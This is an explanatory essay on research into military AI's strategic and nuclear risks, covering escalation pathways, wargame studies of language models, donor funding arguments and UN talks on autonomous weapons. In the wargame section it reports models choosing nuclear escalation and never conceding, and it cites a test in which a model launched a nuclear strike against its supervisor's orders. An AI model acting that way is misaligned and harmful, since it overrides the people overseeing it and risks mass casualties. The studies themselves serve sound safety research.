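# Research on the strategic and catastrophic risks of military AI: who does it, who pays for it and how its gaps could be closed

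## What this research studies and how it differs from work on autonomous weapons

Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, find targets and watch for incoming attacks. Research on the strategic risks of military AI examines how these uses could make war between major powers, or the use of nuclear weapons, more likely or harder to stop. The field is small and draws on nuclear strategy, computer science and the study of global catastrophic risk (events that could kill very large numbers of people across the world). Most of the danger its researchers describe does not involve "killer robots", weapons that attack without a human decision. The field overlaps with the better-known debate over those weapons, and outsiders often mistake it for a branch of that debate.

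### An invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in the second week of a naval stand-off. Software in A's early-warning network, which combines satellite and radar data, classifies a group of heat plumes inside B as a missile launch against A. The plumes actually come from short-range rockets fired in an exercise. The network is part of A's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state warns of attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The duty officer has about three minutes to confirm or reject the alarm. The radar picture is unclear, and the software was right in every drill this year, so she passes the alarm to her superiors. Psychologists call the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, and to look less hard for evidence against it, automation bias.

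A's commander consults a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends options for a person who formally decides. The system's top-ranked option is to move the mobile missile launchers out of their bases, where a strike could destroy them all at once. He gives the order, which is a sensible precaution. B's satellites detect the moving launchers, and B's own software, which has little other information, rates the movement as probable preparation for an attack. B puts its bombers on alert. This is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and neither government intended it.

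Before the alarm, the two states had strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for arms. Each expected its weapons to survive an attack, so waiting carried little risk. A human approved every step that led to this point, yet each leader now has to wonder whether the arsenal will still exist in ten minutes, and waiting looks dangerous.

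Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, would class A's mistake as inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on wrong information. They take this category and three others from the strategist James Johnson. In intentional escalation, a state acts on a belief that AI has given it a first-strike advantage. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes conflict between two nuclear states, for instance by tampering with A's sensors. In accidental escalation, some mixture of human and machine failure causes a launch without any properly informed decision.

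### From military AI to catastrophe

Maas and colleagues name three pathways by which military AI could contribute to a catastrophe. The first is technical failure or operator error, as with the misread plumes and the officer who trusted the reading. Adding automated fail-safes does not always help, because they also make a system more complex and harder to understand. The second is a change in the conditions under which people make decisions, chiefly speed. When events move faster, leaders have less time to find out that an alarm is false. The third is a change in what each side believes about the other's forces, which can happen before anyone deploys anything. If a state thinks a rival's underwater drones can follow its missile submarines, it has reason to fear for its deterrent whether or not the drones work.

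The chapter then describes six ways AI could affect nuclear risk. AI could enter the launch decision itself. It could shorten the time that human decision-makers have. It could be used in systems around NC3, such as power grids and intelligence databases, whose failure would spread to NC3. It could also fill the information that leaders rely on with falsehoods, help an attacker break into NC3, or help one state find and track another's nuclear forces. According to the chapter, few states are seriously interested in automating the launch decision, but there is a precedent. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, once switched on in a crisis, would launch the arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a small number of human operators remained in the chain.

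How much of this counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold. Maas and colleagues set theirs at one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They concede that any such threshold is contestable, but theirs helps to sort the cases. For swarms of small armed drones, they discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, who put the price of a simple lethal drone at $100. If half of the drones fail, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which he doubled to cover delivery. A million deaths would therefore take about two million drones. Maas and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, and they conclude that swarms are unlikely to reach the threshold soon. That forecast predates the mass production of cheap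 attack drones in the war in Ukraine, so the argument from supply is now weaker. The comparison with nuclear weapons has held up better. A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the United States' war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million.

Two of the pathways therefore lead to catastrophe only through war. Faster decision-making or a mistaken belief about a rival's submarines causes deaths only if it leads leaders to start or widen a war, and the toll passes a million only if that war is nuclear or between major powers. Technical failure can kill directly, but the death toll from a faulty targeting system is limited by the weapons attached to it. For anything short of a nuclear arsenal, that toll is far below the threshold unless the error sets off a larger war. Maas and colleagues leave some possible exceptions open for further study, including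 drones that deliver chemical or biological agents, and autonomous weapons controlled by a government intent on genocide.

### How far military use had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 militaries commonly used AI for supporting work, but public sources suggest that its use in nuclear decisions was still mostly a prospect. Weapons that can engage targets without an operator are older than the current AI boom. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 such systems in service, and dozens of countries have for years defended their ships with automatic anti-missile guns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, came later. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report of July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five of them for military planning. In February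 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) described AI as already deployed for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and said that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Senior US defence officials have said that a human will stay in that loop. In September, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), written at Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, judged that AI was increasingly likely to inform national security decisions "at all levels". For the top levels this is a forecast, and states publish little that outsiders could use to check it.

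### The line between this field and work on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Humanitarian and legal work on these weapons concerns whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, whether its use can comply with the laws of war and human rights law, and whether killing by machine offends human dignity even when it is lawful. States have discussed these questions since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and campaigners have long called for a treaty. Maas and colleagues observe that the debate has mostly been about the weapons' qualities, and much less about how many people they could kill.

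Strategic researchers study whether a system makes a great-power or nuclear war more likely, which is a separate question from whether it is lawful. A weapon that complies with the rules of war may still frighten a nuclear rival into a dangerous posture, and an unlawful weapon may have no effect on the nuclear balance. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, relied on this distinction in a 2022 report that steered them towards strategic research. Three cases show how well the distinction holds.

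For lawyers, the standard case is a drone that picks its own targets. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya in fully autonomous mode. That case involves everything humanitarian critics object to but has little bearing on war between nuclear powers. The reverse is true of a naval drone with the same autonomy that loiters near another state's missile submarines. It may carry no weapon, so humanitarian law hardly applies to it, but the other state may take it for a scout sent ahead of a first strike.

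Both humanitarian and strategic researchers need to study targeting lists made by software. A person approves each strike, so the system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The legal duties towards civilians still apply in full, and a hurried reviewer may approve names or coordinates without properly checking them. The strategic risk depends on what is on the list. Some command posts, radars and missile units serve both conventional and nuclear forces, as in China's land- and sea-based forces. Maas and colleagues warn that the victim of a cyberattack on such a dual-use system could read it as an attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and a missile strike would surely be at least as easy to misread. If a list ranks a radar by its value in the conventional battle and doesn't record its nuclear role, a strike on that radar could cause this error even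 if everyone involved follows the law.

The use of AI to summarize intelligence for nuclear commanders falls almost entirely within strategic research. A language model might condense a night's intelligence into one page for the officer who advises on alert levels, and leave out a doubt about one of the sources. No weapon selects a target and no civilian is under attack, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the system. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who must digest too much information may come to carry out a machine's proposals with minimal deliberation, which would effectively leave the machine in charge.

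### What a study looks like: language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Much of the field's work argues from history and theory, because nobody has fought a war between nuclear powers, but some newer work is experimental. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resemble the Cold War powers of about 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other has a larger army, 347 warheads and a leader inclined to take risks. The games used seven scenarios, with stakes ranging from the credibility of an alliance to the survival of a regime, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

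Each turn has three phases. The model first writes an assessment of the situation, its opponent and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces an intention and separately chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides commit before either learns what the other has done. They choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy, conventional fighting and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. The models see the actions described in words, while the researcher scores them on a scale that goes up to 1,000. A nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one that is one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action learns that the change was an accident.

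In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The rates differed between models when measured as a share of the games each model played.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
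| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the 7 per cent represents a single game and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two. In both of those games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and the accident rule moved it to the top. Only Gemini chose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. The most practically important result may be how a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. A test run only without a deadline would have missed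 this change and passed the model as safe.

Payne built on an experiment that Rivera and colleagues had run two years earlier. In each run, one model controlled eight simulated nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 possible actions. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs for each combination. All five models escalated at the outset and tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear use was rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose it, and it made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, against about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. These percentages are shares of actions, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, so the two can't be compared directly. GPT-3.5's 0.21 per cent comes to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run, in a scenario that began with no conflict. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.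 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later test of 12 newer models reached similar results, and that in some runs a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gives them a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome, though he grants that an outsider cannot prove it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the training texts, since the classics of nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but have much less on how to accept a defeat. League and Dawson suspect the design of the game. In their own trial, two AI players found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical weapons. They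 used nuclear weapons only after that side was explicitly instructed to settle the dispute on its terms. The trial had only a handful of runs, and its players wrote their moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

Payne's own rules support the suspicion. Each turn, the side that took the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gains enough territory wins. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such a game rewards aggression. That seems right, since a model that concedes loses territory under these rules. The 95 per cent figure therefore describes three models under one set of incentives and should not be read as the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines were tied to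 particular scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they since have. He also ran every game in English, a gap that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) set out to fill with prompts in other languages. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) instead varies the wording, and adds or removes a sentence that calls the threat existential. League and Dawson think that a few hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario could separate the effect of the goals from that of the menu.

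None of those changes would add a human to the games. As Panda and Reddie put it, games between language models yield data on language models. In the stand-off between A and B, the trouble began when an officer believed her software too readily, and neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues included a human officer in their games.

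## The view that the field is neglected and private money goes far

Someone has to pay for experiments that do include human officers, and for other work on how military AI could start a war. Christian Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, argued that private donors should pay for more of this work, because few do and a modest sum would go a long way. He wrote for the donor adviser Founders Pledge, which published the argument on its own site as the *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. The argument has five steps:

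1. Military AI makes war between great powers, including nuclear war, more likely.
2. The largest organisations that work on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian harm.
3. The people who study the strategic risks are few, and they receive even less money.
4. A treaty banning "killer robots", the remedy with the most advocates, is not the most achievable one.
5. Donors should therefore fund research on strategic risks, along with confidence-building measures among the states most likely to build and use these systems. Such measures are agreed practices, such as a hotline or a rule on giving notice, that make misreadings less likely without limiting arms.

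Ruhl calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could worsen several dangers at once. Besides speed, automation bias and complexity, he fears competition that leaves less room for safety. He separates "flashy" problems from "boring" but neglected ones, and wants donors to take up the boring ones. He also wants them to start with talks between two major powers before trying to include every state.

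The summary has no figures for staff, budgets or how much money the field could absorb. Ruhl writes only that there is a talent shortage and room for funding. The numbers below come from later documents, and none is a count of the field in 2022.

### Why a dollar might do more in a small field

Ruhl's reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. They usually compare problems on three measures:

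- importance: how much good it does to solve one per cent of the problem
- tractability: what percentage of the problem a one per cent rise in spending would solve
- neglectedness: by what percentage one more dollar raises spending

Multiplying the three gives the good done by one more dollar. Small fields score well on neglectedness, since a dollar is a larger share of a small budget. This reflects the idea of diminishing returns, in which the first donors pay for the best projects and later donors choose from what remains. A common simplification is that every doubling of a field's budget solves the same share of its problem.

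Suppose private donors give $2 million a year to work on the strategic risks of military AI. That figure is invented, but Founders Pledge estimates in its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to a related field, unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. Suppose also that donors give $100 million a year to prevent catastrophic pandemics, which fits the "tens to low hundreds of millions" that Founders Pledge reports. Finally, assume that the two problems are equally grave and that each doubling of either budget solves one per cent of the problem it addresses.

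A gift of $1 million raises the military AI budget by half. That is 0.58 of a doubling, so it solves 0.58 per cent of the military AI problem. The same gift raises the pandemic budget by one per cent, or 0.014 of a doubling, and solves 0.014 per cent of that problem. It therefore does about 41 times as much good in military AI. If military AI were only a tenth as serious a problem as pandemics, the gift would still do about four times as much good there.

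This result assumes that doubling the budget achieves as much in one field as in the other. If armies will not show outsiders their systems and rival governments will not discuss them, a doubling might solve only 0.01 per cent of the military AI problem, and the pandemic gift would do about two and a half times as much good. The small budget may itself be a sign that money achieves little in this field, since donors may have examined it and rejected it. They may also have overlooked it, and somebody would have to ask them to find out which.

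Counting only private money can also mislead. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI rose from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Suppose one per cent of the 2023 sum, which is a guess, paid for secret studies of how these systems fail or cause escalation. Those studies would receive $92 million a year, so the $1 million gift would raise total spending by only about one per cent, and nearly all of the 41-fold advantage would disappear. A fair comparison would also add government spending on pandemics, which is large.

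Someone who shares Ruhl's view could reply that secret work is a poor substitute for public work, because a classified American study cannot reassure Beijing and outside experts cannot check it. The argument seems right for talks and for rules that both sides must accept. It is less convincing for testing early-warning software, because outsiders don't have access to the government's software.

### How much military AI adds to the danger

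Some of the people Ruhl had to persuade were effective altruists. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, said in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that parts of the movement seemed sceptical about the importance of autonomous weapons.

More of them accept the danger of great-power war in general. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people choosing a career, puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three. Its author's best guess is that war has between a 0.05 and 2 per cent chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's prospects) in the next century.

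The guide also contains a serious objection to Ruhl's first step. Most wars have not started by accident, and the next one between great powers is more likely to start because a leader chooses it. Technical false alarms have become rarer as monitoring systems have improved. If leaders mostly choose war, software that misreads a heat plume matters less than the quarrel between the two governments.

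This weakens the case for work on accidents more than the case for work on what rivals believe about each other. 80,000 Hours lists uncertainty and misperception among the reasons leaders choose to fight, and Founders Pledge gives a Cold War example in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*. In the 1950s, American experts were convinced the Soviet Union had a stockpile of intercontinental missiles, and they led a sprint to build more of their own. A 1961 intelligence estimate revealed that the Soviets had four when the sprint began, while the United States had about forty. A rival's software is harder to count than its missiles, so a similar mistake about AI is easy to imagine.

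The size of the added danger is much harder to estimate. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns of "escalation spirals" that people start and then cannot control, but does not measure the risk. If military AI accounted for, say, three per cent of the one-in-three chance of war, it would add one percentage point, which is a great deal for a danger of this size. Ruhl's summary gives no estimate to replace this invented figure, and without one the importance of the problem remains a matter of judgement.

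### Who was already doing the work

Humanitarian groups have moved closer to the strategic researchers since 2022. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, used to work only on autonomous weapons. In its 2025 annual report, it says it has widened its mandate to include AI for targeting and decision support. But its stated reasons are harm to civilians and the destruction of infrastructure, concerns that apply much more directly to targeting software than to early warning or nuclear command.

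Whether there are few strategic researchers depends on who counts as one. 80,000 Hours calls war "a lot less neglected" than some of its other top problems, because thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on it. But it says experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks of advanced AI are "sorely needed", which supports Ruhl's narrower claim. Three years after his report, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still described the effects of AI on combat systems and military decision-making as "understudied".

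Others had studied and funded the subject before Ruhl and Founders Pledge did. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had published a report on AI, international stability and confidence-building measures (CNAS 2021). Paul Scharre, who co-wrote it, said in *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures* that a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York had paid for the report.

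Founders Pledge then acted on Ruhl's advice. As it recounts in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave CNAS $100,000 in 2023 to explore an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". A second fund, run by the charity Effektiv Spenden, gave another $100,000 on Founders Pledge's recommendation. At a workshop for the project, one participant said that more person-hours had gone into confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined. Ruhl thought this was true. If fifty people had attended for eight hours, that would have been 400 person-hours, or ten weeks of one person's work, and the 2021 report alone may well have taken longer. The remark is better evidence of how small the field felt to people in it than of its actual size.

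Other donors have since joined, so the subject is less neglected than it was in 2022. The Carnegie Corporation of New York lists a project on confidence-building measures at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House among the first awards of a new consortium of nuclear funders. The talent shortage Ruhl describes also limits what more money can do at first. Until new people have trained, a grant to one institute may just draw researchers away from another.

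### A treaty, or smaller agreements

Ruhl's doubts about a ban have held up so far, though the campaign for binding rules has gained support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. The resolution arranged consultations but did not ban any weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls international regulation "both essential and within reach" and says states have spent more than a decade on the groundwork. *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported in September 2026 that countries had reached an agreement, but not on the binding rules the ICRC wants.

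The usual reply is that a large majority means little if the states with the most capable forces stay outside it. A joint declaration commits states to much less than a treaty does, yet China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined to sign one at a summit on military AI in Spain, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports.

Part of the dispute, however, is about what counts as a ban. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls a blanket ban on AI technologies "both unfeasible and unrealistic", and Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider a ban on all military uses of AI likely infeasible. The ICRC wants to prohibit only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Scharre and Lamberth also think arms control may be possible in specific cases. Ruhl's objection is strong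 against a general ban, but it does not rule out a narrow treaty that the major powers have their own reasons to accept.

The refusals in Spain also cast doubt on Ruhl's own remedy, because a government that will not sign a declaration may not want a rule on how its drones behave near a rival's ships either. But historically, confidence-building measures have served each side's interest without limiting its arsenal. CNAS points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, one of several steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to try to avoid miscalculation while they remained enemies. Ruhl adds that officials in Washington may find military AI easier to take up than AI safety in general, because it bears directly on national security.

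Applying the Cold War model to AI raises a problem of verification. An observer on a ship can count another ship's guns, but a remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous one in its software, which nobody can check from a distance. The CNAS project therefore covered all uncrewed systems. It also found a gap that a small grant can plausibly help to fill. The United States and China agreed rules for military encounters in 2014 and 2015, but the definitions in the 2014 text seem to leave out uncrewed vessels. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then made proposals for the Indo-Pacific.

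Founders Pledge also pays for Track II dialogues, which are talks between non-officials of rival states, including a $100,000 grant for talks on military AI that the Brookings Institution holds with Chinese experts. Because participants may lie or spy, it says organisers should meet in third countries, brief people beforehand and check claims against other sources. Talks might also speed up the race by alerting each side to what the other is building, but Founders Pledge thinks that governments without this information prepare for the worst case, which is more dangerous. That is plausible where a state overestimates its rival, but accurate information could speed up the race where a state has underestimated its rival. Founders Pledge accepts that slower competition could delay technologies that make war less destructive, and judges the trade worthwhile. It lists the right number of dialogues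 as an open question, and the claim that an extra dollar goes far depends a good deal on the answer.

### What Founders Pledge made of its predictions in 2026

Four years after the report, Matt Lerner, who leads research at Founders Pledge, reviewed its predictions in *What happens when war gets automated?*. The clearest miss was a forecast the report had cited from Metaculus, a site that collects predictions, on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025. The question resolved "no" in January 2025. Lerner calls it "a close one" and mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. He does not repeat the probability that forecasters had given, which matters because a single "no" is strong evidence against a forecast of 90 per cent but very weak evidence against one of 20.

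The report cited Aguirre's drone estimate, which puts the cost of each death below $400. Lerner writes that Ukraine's drones are "almost there" and can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. That is still two and a half times the $400 figure.

The report had also predicted a race to the bottom on safety, and battlefield decisions so fast that they become catastrophic. Lerner thinks the prediction about speed may already have come true in the American campaign against Iran. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* reports 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds, and says that people approved most targeting decisions but no longer originated them. These figures support the claim about speed, but they do not show that speed caused a mistake or widened the war, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to respond with.

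Most of this review is about small drones and targeting. It includes a current Metaculus forecast of a 75 per cent chance that "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people, will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Ruhl had listed "killer robots" among the subjects that already received attention, and he based his case to donors on the risks of great-power and nuclear war. No such war has occurred, but one would expect that in any four-year period, whether or not military AI had raised the risk. Lerner's best evidence on those risks is the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear launch, which he describes as the product of years of patient work. He notes that Founders Pledge funded dialogues that preceded it.

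Founders Pledge has spread its own money over a wider set of risks. Its *2025 Impact Report* describes ten grants, mostly for nuclear diplomacy, advanced AI and biosecurity, and none mainly for research on military uses of AI. The fund granted $1.68 million that year and still held $7.46 million in December, most of which it planned to spend in the following quarters. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that over $1 million went to testing the most advanced commercial AI models and coordinating the groups that work on their governance. The programme still lists confidence-building measures for military AI among its priorities.

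## The view that other work should come first

Most people who disagree with Ruhl accept that military AI can be dangerous but would spend additional money on something else. Humanitarian campaigners would spend it on binding rules, because AI already helps armies choose whom to kill. Many donors who worry about AI in general would spend it on work on the risks from the most advanced civilian systems. Some scholars of nuclear strategy doubt that AI will affect deterrence much, meaning the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear-armed states from attacking one another.

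### Rules for the weapons and software in use now

Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with enormous numbers of casualties, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here"), a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. Campaigners think work on strikes like these should come first. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the peace organisation PAX, argues that decision-support systems shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, until people no longer have meaningful control. It also accuses technology companies of abandoning their own ethical limits on military work.

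The legal argument starts from the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. That makes it hard to weigh the harm to civilians in advance and to say afterwards who should answer for a mistake. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get hold of such weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that a failure to act quickly "will cost lives".

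The campaigners want a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the others. In September 2026 the expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on elements for such an instrument. Human Rights Watch judged the text good enough to start negotiations, but complained that Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened it (*UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas an earlier draft covered all international law.

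The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted them to approve one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On 21 November, the delegates instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on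 autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

This outcome came despite wide support for negotiations. In October 163 states had backed a resolution calling for them in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2025) had already accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using that power. In November Russia led the opposition. Antena 3 reports that American delegates looked for a compromise but would not commit to a binding text, and that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding one. China said it was open to a new protocol. Some governments argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. States can write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008, though the nuclear powers could refuse to join.

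The treaty is also poorly suited to the present harm. In August experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that there was still no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Most of the targeting software used in Gaza and Iran falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the treaty would not cover it. Privacy International and PAX avoid this problem by asking for binding rules on all military AI, including decision support, but the Geneva mandate is narrower. The strike counts also don't show how many of the dead would have survived if the same armies had drawn up their target lists by hand.

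Someone who wants to fund strategic research can reply that even a small rise in the risk of nuclear war would mean many expected deaths. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, cites estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. He thinks a large nuclear war would probably kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of war by a tenth of its present value, the expected number of deaths would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million. The low figure is a tenth of 0.5 per cent multiplied by a billion, and few conventional wars kill that many people.

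But the result depends on Aguirre's assumption that the rise is a tenth. If it were a thousandth, the range would be 5,000 to about 1.5 million expected deaths, and the lower end would no longer outweigh the toll of a current war. Campaigners can also reject the method, since a state's duty to the family in a house it is about to bomb is no smaller because a larger disaster is possible elsewhere.

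The two causes overlap more than this comparison suggests. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) quotes that year's UN resolution, which lists an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns. A strong treaty could therefore serve both causes. The September draft is a poor candidate for such a treaty because it no longer includes the wording on predictability and traceability that a rival state would most want to see. The draft now offers less than it did to a donor who cares about nuclear war, and the campaign's main obstacle is a handful of governments that more money may not persuade.

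### Advanced AI before military AI

Some people who fund work on catastrophic risk consider today's military systems less important than future AI. They fear that developers will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, or that the first country to have it will dominate all the others. Either outcome could be permanent, whereas humanity has so far recovered from its wars.

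Under the effective altruists' doubling rule, the good an extra dollar does depends on the stakes divided by the money already spent. If AGI were 100 times as serious a problem as military AI and received 20 times the money, an extra dollar would do five times as much good on AGI as on military AI. If AGI received 200 times the money, the dollar would do twice as much good on military AI. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the stakes.

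In his 2020 post, written partly to persuade this group, Aguirre argued that autonomous weapons are a rehearsal for AGI. Both involve government secrecy, unpredictable systems and a race in which each side fears coming second. Bodies that write rules for civilian AI, such as the OECD, tend to exclude military questions to make agreement easier, so rivals get no practice at the bargaining an AGI race would demand.

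He also pointed to a technical problem that the two share. An army wants to know in advance what its own autonomous weapons will do, but when such weapons fight each other, the enemy can exploit predictable behavior. Designers therefore have a reason to make the weapons improvise, as well as to make them faster than the enemy's. The resulting weapons react to one another too quickly for a person to step in, and in ways that neither side foresaw. Better AI makes this worse, because a more capable system can act in more ways that its owner doesn't expect.

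One reader of the post thought it at least 30 per cent likely that the first very powerful AI would come out of work on science, engineering or commercial services, where treaties about warfare seem the wrong tool. He also feared that an ineffective treaty would use up governments' and companies' goodwill towards global rules. A requirement to keep a human in the loop, for example, changes little if that human sits in an office and presses "confirm" without understanding the factors behind the system's decision. Another reader argued that laws and treaties have to be simple and easy to check, so they don't suit some problems. He thought that people who campaign for unsuitable rules lose the trust they will need when they later ask for rules on AGI.

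Aguirre answered that agreements tend to make further agreements easier, and that armed forces will adopt some policy on these weapons whether or not outsiders take part. He thought arms control, such as the ban on biological weapons, was a better comparison than regulation of industry. But he conceded that a treaty on powerful AI would matter more if one had to choose, and that work on weapons would be less useful as a precedent if private companies built AGI with little military involvement.

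That concession matters more now than it did in 2020, because private companies build the leading models. But the separation from the military is less clear. Privacy International and PAX list Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that supply armed forces with cloud services, software and generative AI. This supports Aguirre's claim that the two problems are connected, but weakens his claim that autonomous weapons were "the easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate. He based that claim partly on the lack of a strong interest group pushing for the weapons, and by 2026 companies had a great deal of money at stake. If the Geneva talks were practice for negotiating over AGI, they went badly, though it is useful to learn this before those negotiations begin.

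The readers' objections are mostly to treaty campaigns, and are weaker against the research and confidence-building measures that Ruhl proposed. A study of how officers respond to false alarms, for example, does not use up diplomatic goodwill. It could still be a poor use of money if AGI is near and a talented researcher could have worked on that instead.

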